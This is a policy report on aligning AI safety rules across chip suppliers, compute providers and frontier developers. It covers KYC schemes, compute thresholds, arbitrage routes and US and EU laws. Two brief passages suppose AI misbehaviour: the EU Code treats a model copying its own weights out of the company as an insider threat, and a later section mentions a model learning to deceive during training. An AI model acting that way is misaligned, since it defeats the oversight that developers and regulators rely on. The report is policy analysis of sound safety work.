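# Harmonising Safety Obligations across Frontier AI Developers, Compute Providers and Chip Suppliers

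## The three layers and what aligning their rules would mean

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Training one, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data, takes tens of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. Three groups of companies, or layers, are involved. Chip suppliers design, make or sell the processors. Compute providers run the data centres and supply computing power ("compute") to others, or to their own research arm, for training and running models. Frontier developers, also called labs, train the models and decide what to release.

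Some governments and researchers fear that a future model could carry out cyberattacks, help someone build a biological weapon, or act in ways its developer did not intend. Most of the rules written in response apply to a single layer. Export controls restrict where advanced chips may go, a few safety laws bind developers, and compute providers in most countries have no duties specific to AI. A company that wants to avoid a rule can therefore look for a layer or country without it. One proposed remedy is harmonisation, which means aligning rules across firms, sectors or countries. Its chances of success depend on how much of a training run the companies in each layer can observe and what they can stop.

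### One training run, from chip design to finished model

Work on the chips for a training run begins years before the training itself. A company such as Nvidia designs them, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. Very few factories can do this work, which is one reason regulators take an interest in hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a standard reference on the subject, lists this concentration among four features that make compute practical to regulate. The others are that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and that chips and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to count or withhold.

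The chip supplier knows most about a customer on the day of sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists what a US exporter could record about each customer who buys more than a set number of restricted chips in a year: the customer's identity and beneficial owner (whoever ultimately owns or controls it), its corporate affiliations, the sites where the chips will run, their intended use, and the results of checks against government blacklists. A duty to collect such facts is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, the banking term for a requirement that a business establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service.

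Several of those entries are promises about the future. The supplier can refuse a sale but has little power after delivery. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use. Export controls depend on someone being able to verify a chip's use after sale and detect its diversion through a third country, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the controls provide neither ability. Meters built into chips could change this, but Ansari rates them as still needing research. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them.

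The chips then go into a data centre, whose owner supplies power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The owner may train models itself or rent out the machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to study what a compute provider learns from a rental. Providers already hold customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. For billing, they record which chips a customer rented and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify. They track power draw and network traffic to keep the machines running properly, and some track how heavily each chip is used. By design, they do not normally see the customer's code, data or model.

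These records can indicate whether a job is probably training and roughly how large it is. The evidence on identifying training comes mainly from laboratory studies. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but warn that the researchers who tested them had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. In the more recent *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using routine chip readings such as power and temperature, but were less accurate on the most heavily disguised jobs.

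A compute provider has power over a customer only while the customer is renting from it. During that time, it can suspend the customer's account in the middle of a run, or hold back capacity until the customer shows that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues base their proposal to make providers intermediaries between regulators and developers on this power. However, while a provider can shut out a customer, it cannot reliably single out one dangerous model among that customer's jobs without looking at code or data.

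Only the developer can see the training data, the training method and, once it runs tests, the model's capabilities. It can halt the training run, withhold the model or restrict who uses it. If it publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), none of the three layers can recall the copies. Outsiders depend heavily on what the developer tells them. Ansari compares the EU, the US and the UK and finds that none has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

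| Layer | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Buyer, owner, number of chips, declared site and use | The sale | Where the chips go later and what they run |
| Compute provider | Customer, chips and hours used, power, probable type and size of a job | Access to its own machines, at any time | Code, data, the model's capabilities |
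| Frontier developer | Code, data, size of the run, test results | The run and the release | Little about its own run; nothing about a rival's |

### Measuring a run and measuring a chip

Laws measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. US rules and proposals have tended to use 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates the computing cost at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. These costs fall over time, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies.

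A compute provider can estimate the figure from its bills:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

A customer who rents 20,000 chips for 90 days is billed for 43.2 million chip-hours. If every chip ran throughout at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold. Large runs fall well short of the peak, and at 40% the total would be about 6.2 × 10^25, which is below it. Only the higher figure can be calculated from the bill. The customer may also have divided the time among twenty equal jobs of about 3 × 10^24 operations each, none of which would reach even the EU's threshold. As Heim and colleagues observe, a customer's total sets an upper bound on any single job. A more exact estimate requires checking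 the type of job or getting a declaration from the customer.

Export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), because a chip on sale has not yet performed any operations. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits used to represent each number). A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. If the same chip can perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the result is again 16,000, so quoting its speed for shorter numbers does not change its TPP.

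TPP thus measures a chip's speed and FLOP measures total computation, so converting between them requires the number of chips and the hours of use. A buyer can make up for a low TPP with more chips, which Ansari lists among the things that export controls cannot currently detect. Harmonising a chip rule with a rule for developers therefore requires the chip count and hours of use as well as matching thresholds, and the compute provider is the company that has those two numbers.

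### Companies in more than one layer

In practice, some companies operate in more than one of the three layers. Google designs AI chips called TPUs, runs a cloud business and trains the Gemini models through Google DeepMind. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of those chips. Google used to offer TPUs only through its cloud, but its executives now describe a hardware business as well, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). The Russian trade publication ServerNews, in *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, lists Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Gemini, among the customers that take TPUs into their own data centres. Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, also publishes its own Nemotron models.

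OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Meta's and Google's laboratories use their parent companies' hardware. SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's developer xAI, trains models and also rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A duty on compute providers could therefore cover most of the capacity by applying to only a few firms, but those firms have large stakes in what the capacity produces.

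Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. An amended version lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes even for capacity it doesn't use: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Press accounts of how much Amazon has invested so far range from $13 billion to about $18 billion, but either figure makes it a major backer. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI and one of its hosts.

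One difficulty this overlap creates for regulators is that there may be no customer to check within a single corporate group. When Google DeepMind trains on Google's chips in Google's data centres, a KYC duty that covers only sales and rentals does not apply. Heim and colleagues argue that the law should cover internal use, so that no company can avoid a duty by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim were more tentative, saying only that covering in-house compute could be desirable and needed more study.

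Between separate companies, the problem is incentives. If Amazon had to report suspicious training by Anthropic, it would be reporting a customer that owes it at least $110 billion and in which it holds shares. It would also be gathering details of a competitor's work, and Anthropic already warns investors that the clouds have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Yet Amazon does not control Anthropic by the usual legal tests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, its shares carry no votes and it has no seat on the board. A law that defined a corporate group by voting control would therefore treat the two companies as unrelated.

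### Regulatory arbitrage and its routes

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its risk stays the same. A developer engages in it by training an unchanged model under another company's name, but not by training a smaller and safer model to stay under a threshold, which is the response the legislator hoped for. Intent is harder to establish, because most of the arrangements below also have ordinary commercial reasons.

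The most familiar route is to move to another country. If one country requires a developer to notify the government before a large training run and its neighbour does not, the developer can rent a data centre across the border, train there and sell the model in both. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and the paper treats the warning as part of an industry case against oversight. It is unclear how easily developers would move, and moving helps them avoid only rules tied to the place of training. A rule tied to sale in a market applies wherever the model was trained, though the developer can still give up that market.

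A company can also rent access to chips that it may not buy. Export controls do not cover this use because the chips never cross a border. Egan and Heim noted that in 2023 Chinese companies could not import the most advanced US chips but could lawfully use them through a cloud service, with no formal mechanism for oversight. US lawmakers have worked on this gap ever since, up to a rule on remote access in November 2026.

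If the law obliges compute providers to check their customers, a developer that owns its data centre has no provider to check it. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in doing the same. They may simply want cheaper and more secure capacity, but a duty that covered only rented compute would stop applying to their training as they moved it in-house.

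A company on an export blacklist can also ask a trading firm in a third country to order the chips, so that the supplier sees only an unknown but lawful buyer with a plausible address. The question about beneficial owners is meant to catch this, but it depends on honest answers or diligent checks, and customers can falsify much of what they tell a provider. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a client's owners. This is expensive, but few customers rent enough compute to warrant it.

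Splitting a training run between providers is like what criminals do when they break a large payment into smaller ones to stay below the amount that a bank must report. Suppose that providers must report customers who use more than 10^26 operations. A developer that needs 1.2 × 10^26 could place half with each of two providers, and neither would have to report it. Physical limits offer some protection against this. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required chips in one location, but Ansari now counts methods for training across distant sites among the main threats to rules based on compute. Ansari also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains capability with fewer operations, which can keep it below a threshold even when all reports are accurate.

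### Three meanings of harmonisation

Calls to harmonise rules can mean quite different things, and the differences decide which of these routes an aligned system could close.

Identical duties, the simplest kind, require everyone in scope to do the same thing. In their study of how governments and companies compete over AI regulation, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C worldwide after the EU made it compulsory. One jurisdiction's rule spread everywhere because making two versions of a product cost more than making one. For AI, identical duties make sense between countries within a single layer, for instance if every government required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. They make much less sense between layers, because a chip supplier has no model to test for dangerous capabilities. Some duties, such as reporting a serious security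 breach, could still apply to all three layers.

A second approach is to align outcomes and let each country choose its own methods. Many countries accept one another's driving licences although their tests differ, because each trusts that the other's drivers are competent enough. Similarly, one country might require a developer to commission an outside audit while another sends government testers, with each accepting the other's result. The weak point is that governments must judge whether two systems are equivalent, and a government eager to attract data centres has a reason to judge generously.

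Linked duties give parties different tasks that support one another. An airline must check a passenger's identity, keep a record and refuse boarding in certain cases. Border officers do a different job, but the rules they enforce would be far weaker without the airline's check. In AI, a compute provider could similarly withhold a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Linked duties can also reach across borders. Egan and Heim report a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the developer Inflection, that the US should allow sales of its most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. A data centre in a country with no AI law would then still have to accept those standards to get the chips.

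None of these kinds of alignment guarantees stricter rules. Countries can also align on weak rules, and Lancieri and colleagues regard that as the greater danger because companies might persuade governments everywhere to require very little. They expect rules to fragment in the near term, since governments treat compute as a matter of national power and will cooperate only where the gains are clear. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between the risk of arbitrage when rules differ and the drawbacks of fragmentation when countries insist on their own rules and enforce them.

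Whether alignment closes a route around the rules depends on the route and the kind of alignment. Identical reporting duties in two countries would remove the reason to move between them, but wouldn't cover a developer that builds its own computing capacity if both laws mention only rented capacity. A linked duty can expose an intermediary if the company doing the checking has the information and a reason to use it. Even identical duties on every provider would not catch a training run split among them unless someone added up their records.

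## Laws that bind only developers: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

So far, governments have mainly aligned the AI safety rules that apply to developers. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have a law on severe risks from frontier models, and the four laws place similar requirements on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It finds broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' dangers and reduce them, but much less agreement on which models, harms and companies the rules should cover.

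### What a developer must do

The EU's AI Act covers the most models. It calls the developer a "provider", meaning the company that puts a model on the market, not one that rents out computers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, in addition to basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to a voluntary Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

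The Code requires signatories to decide which attackers they will protect their model's weights from. These must include at least criminals and other non-state outsiders, as well as insiders, a category that covers a model copying itself out of the company. Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test each new frontier model, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. A developer can skip outside testing if it cannot find qualified evaluators or if the model is similar to one already considered safe.

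California's SB 53 became the template for the other two state laws. It applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they will recognise and respond to dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

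SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law makes a company's own framework binding, and a company that breaks its framework can be fined, but the law sets no limit on acceptable risk. A company may change its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

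New York repealed the original text of its law in 2026 and replaced it with one much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law and requires the framework to cover nearly the same topics, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners.

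Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline and the ownership statement, and added an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has followed the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

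| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the full set of duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
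| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use | Annual audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

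The state deadlines and fines in the table come from the statutes, because summaries of these laws are not always reliable. CSIS, for instance, gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but the statute sets it at 72 hours. CSIS also has California's SB 53 starting in January 2027, while DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026. The New York date comes from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the general Illinois date from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

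Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets a much higher maximum fine than the American laws do. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Where similar duties diverge

The same event may create a duty for a developer under one of these laws but not under another. If hackers steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU Code requires the developer to report the theft within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. In the three states, unauthorised access to weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft could therefore go unreported there until someone used the stolen model to do harm, when a report is least useful.

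The state laws also require less of smaller companies. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue must publish a short report about each model and notify the state of incidents. It does not need a framework, and in Illinois it does not need an audit. The clauses that set the main fines in all three states name only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty a smaller one would face for failing to report. Revenue is a poor measure of a company's ability to train such models, because investors' money alone could cover the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations, about $70 million by the estimate cited earlier.

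The number of models each threshold covers is uncertain. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Its figures come from Epoch AI, which has to estimate training compute from outside the companies, so the count is better treated as a minimum. If the count is roughly right, the EU's rules cover several times as many models as the American rules do.

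All three states have made some provision for a future federal law. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. These provisions harmonise obligations by accepting equivalent outcomes. Congress could still override the state laws outright. CSIS describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years while adopting much of their content.

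The laws have grown more alike partly by becoming weaker. An early version of New York's law would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed the ban. They also dropped compulsory outside evaluation after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage. CSIS suggests that once California had settled on a mild text, other states moved towards it. This gives some support to Lancieri and colleagues' worry that laws will align on weak rules, although Illinois copied the common text and added to it.

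### What the laws leave out

None of the four laws imposes frontier safety duties on compute providers or chip suppliers. The EU's rules also cover companies that modify someone else's model, and the Illinois act specifies what auditors' reports must contain. According to CSIS, even the EU legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered duties for compute providers. California did consider them in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The only compute provider that SB 53 deals with is CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state might one day build for researchers.

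The omission affects even duties that seem to concern only the developer. A developer must describe how it protects its unreleased weights, but if it rents its computers, the weights are on another company's machines. It can ask for protection in its contract with the compute provider, but none of these four laws requires the provider to tell the authorities if it discovers a break-in.

The state laws cover corporate groups only in part. An affiliate's revenue counts towards the $500 million test, so Google DeepMind qualifies through its parent company whatever its own revenue. Affiliation requires control, which Amazon's stake in Anthropic probably does not give it. The ownership statements required in New York and Illinois could reveal such stakes, because a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5%. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own at least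 50%, so if Anthropic completes its stock-market listing, it would no longer have to name an investor with a stake the size of Amazon's.

Cloud and hardware companies in Europe have other duties. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important services, requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and give authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Such a warning could reveal a theft of model weights. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, and the Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy performance. None of these laws requires a compute provider to find out whether a customer is training a frontier model or has assessed the model's risks.

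The European Commission announced its planned Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025 with the stated goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Act could attach safety conditions to the new capacity, but expanding supply does not require any.

### The case for stopping at the developer

A law that binds only developers puts the duties on the companies that know most about their models and control them most, and spares the many businesses that use or host AI. CSIS warns that duties on other companies in the chain could heavily burden small firms, and considers the developer-only approach more acceptable to the industry.

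*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating developers as companies. It proposes that a law should apply to a company because of the company's own characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and should then look at how the whole company manages risk. It contrasts this approach with laws triggered by a property of one model, such as its training compute, and with laws that regulate each use of AI.

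Their objection to compute thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved by using more computation to answer each question after training. A training threshold does not count that computation. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to define. Legislators have to decide whether to count the computation companies use to generate training data with other models, and the computation used in failed runs. If states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, and developers would have a reason to arrange their accounting to stay below the threshold. The three state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but leave open whether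 generated data and failed runs count.

Rules on uses have the opposite weakness, because some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns to deceive people during training, a business that later buys access to it can hardly detect this. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or connect two models that are dangerous only in combination. They compare frontier developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs are different, because a pill already on the pharmacy shelf doesn't become more dangerous when its manufacturer grows careless.

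A spending test would close some of the gaps in the state laws. It would cover investor-funded start-ups with no revenue, and a developer could not avoid it by splitting a run between two compute providers, since it would pay for both parts. Spending also appears in a company's accounts, which outsiders already have reasons to check. But this is an argument about how best to regulate developers, and it is compatible with also wanting compute providers to confirm what developers report.

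### Relying on developers' own reports

Under a developer-only law, the regulator gets most of its information from the company it regulates. The developer adds up its own training operations, so it makes the first decision on whether the law applies to it. It also writes the framework, assesses its models, judges whether an event was an incident and chooses what to redact. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A regulator would need other evidence to know that a statement was false.

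Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They write that the public depends on large developers to learn what frontier AI can do, that this "may be disturbing", and that it will probably remain necessary even with strong regulation and many more independent testers. They are probably right about capabilities, since testing a model requires access to it and a great deal of expertise. But a compute provider already has billing records that set an upper limit on the size of a training run, as the previous section showed.

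California's legislators seem to have noticed the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and to favour definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. The law does not give the department access to compute providers' records for this purpose.

Audits partly meet the objection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the developer selects and pays the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the developer's own framework, which may be undemanding. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted report. An audit also begins only after a company has acknowledged that it is a large frontier developer, so it cannot expose a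 company that has avoided the law's requirements by understating its training compute.

Regulators can also get information from employees. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, while New York removed similar protections from its final text. In the EU, the AI Office can ask a developer for information and for access to test its models. Each of these helps a regulator learn more about a company it already knows about. A whistleblower might also reveal an undeclared training run, but regulators can't rely on that happening.

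### Have developers moved to avoid the laws?

It is too early to tell from developers' behaviour whether these laws lead them to train models elsewhere. By October 2026, SB 53 had been in force for nine months and the EU's enforcement powers for about two months, while the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Companies usually choose sites for large data centres years ahead, based on factors such as power, land and tax, so even a clear shift in location would be hard to attribute to a safety law.

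Releases are just as hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of vetted organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws. CSIS treats this as a voluntary decision, in line with commitments leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and notes that no authority could have compelled it. Companies' influence on the laws is better documented than the reverse. Industry opposition helped remove outside evaluation from New York's bill before it took effect.

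The scope of these laws also weakens the incentive to move. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and the EU's covers models on its market wherever they were trained. A developer could still gain by training a model abroad and keeping it for its own use there, for example to speed up its research or trade on financial markets. New York's act would not apply to that model, and the EU's would give regulators little power over it before it reached the EU market. The compute provider might then be the only other company that knew about the training run, and neither law would require it to report what it knew.

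## Early US attempts to bind developers and computing clusters together

In 2023 and 2024, the US government and California's legislature each tried to impose duties of this kind on compute providers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports from developers, owners of large computing clusters and cloud companies. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer able to train a frontier model on them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the federal order in January 2025. Two research papers from the same period explain in more detail than either legal text how such duties could work.

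### A KYC scheme for the largest customers

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their largest customers. The threshold for these checks would initially be the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then leading models, and government and industry would review it regularly. A provider would usually know in advance who would cross the threshold, because an order for thousands of chips goes through a sales team. For other customers, it would count chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

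The count would include experiments and restarted runs as well as the final training run, so a customer's total may be two to four times what the finished model needed. A customer with a total of 10^26 operations might have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. The scheme would lead to unnecessary checks on some customers, but it would not require inspecting their code.

Next, the customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and personal details of everyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control. The provider would check these against government registries and ask what the computing power was for. If the customer planned to sublet the chips, the provider would ask to whom. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had rented chips to run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one.

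Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include customers who were on the Entity List (the US export blacklist), had unclear funding or had strong links to a country of concern. It might also include those who requested far more computing power than the leading models of the day had needed. This last sign is the most relevant to AI safety, because the government could use it to anticipate a big jump in capability even when the customer was respectable.

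The government could use the same checks to enforce other rules. A provider would refuse large amounts of computing power to a company on the Entity List unless it had a licence. If safety practices became compulsory, the provider could ask for confirmation that the customer followed them. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order providers to cut customers off. Egan and Heim want penalties large enough to make providers comply, because US banks largely ignored a similar reporting duty until regulators began to impose serious fines. They also want allied countries to adopt the scheme, since customers could otherwise move to foreign providers.

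The scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing power, including some specialised models that could help design chemical weapons. Egan and Heim accept this gap because a threshold low enough to catch such models would burden many businesses and give the government more information than it could use.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers secure models, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules. Verification goes furthest beyond a KYC check. If a customer rents enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations but declares that it is training several smaller models, the provider compares the declaration with its own measurements of how the chips are working. If the two agree, the regulator need not learn anything about the customer. If they conflict, the provider asks for an explanation and refers the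 case to the regulator if the answer is unsatisfactory. This protects business secrets but lets the provider decide which cases the regulator sees.

A provider cannot confirm everything a regulator might want to know, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test, because that can depend on code and data the provider does not see. Heim and colleagues suggest "confidential computing", in which protected areas of a chip let a customer prove one fact about a job while hiding the rest. In 2024, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose. If the customer was also careful, providers' security could stop most opportunistic attackers but probably not a state-backed hacking group, so Heim and colleagues recommend higher security standards for data centres able to train frontier models.

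The whole arrangement depends on the provider being willing to report its customers. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider with close financial ties both gain from rapid progress, and so have unusually strong reasons to agree on false reports. They propose several safeguards:

- outside scrutiny, including spot checks and direct inspections by the regulator
- a whistleblower scheme for employees
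- rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, on the model of the "prudential" rules that banks must meet to stay in business
- operating licences, or access to the newest chips, that a provider could lose if it broke the rules
- limits on the closest partnerships, possibly through competition law.

The independence rules would be much harder to introduce now than in 2024. Anthropic, for example, has since promised large minimum payments to its three main cloud providers, all of which also invest in it. Inspections and whistleblower rewards would not require changes to those contracts.

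### Executive Order 14110 and its two proposed rules

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, imposed duties on developers and compute providers. The Commerce Department drafted two rules to implement those duties.

| Who had the duty | What they had to do | Threshold | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Report its training of large models, its protection of the weights and the results of safety tests | 10^26 operations, or less for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | September 2024 |
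| Owner of a computing cluster | Report its existence, location and total computing power | 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between machines | September 2024 |
| US cloud company | Report a foreign customer that trained a large model | 10^26 operations | January 2024 |
| US cloud company and its foreign resellers | Verify and record the identity of every foreign customer | None | January 2024 |

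Under the two main thresholds, a cluster too small to report could train a model large enough to report. Reaching the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the 16-bit rate used in the earlier example. But about 33,000 of them, running at 40% of their peak for 90 days, would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the cluster threshold would miss some data centres capable of frontier training.

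The laws available to the president determined who had to report. The duties on developers and cluster owners were based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from American companies to assess the country's industry. The duties on cloud companies relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, so these companies had to report only foreign customers.

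As a result, the government would rarely have had two independent reports on the same training run. An American developer would report its own run, but the order did not require its cloud company to confirm the figures. The government would learn of a foreign developer's run only from its American cloud company. To close this gap, Heim and colleagues recommended extending the cloud companies' checks to domestic developers.

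The government also had little power to act on what it learned. It could make a cloud company restrict a foreign customer, or all customers from a particular country, but only where there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity. No provision allowed it to make a cloud company stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

The customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 was partly a measure against hackers. It covered every foreign customer, however small, because it also implemented an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign criminals from renting American servers anonymously. Heim and colleagues report that a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications criticised such checks, arguing that they would do little against cyber threats, raise privacy problems and make US cloud companies less competitive. These objections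 are weaker against checks limited to the few customers able to train a frontier model.

The second rule, which Commerce proposed in September 2024, would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. It would also have raised the connection speed threshold for reporting a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

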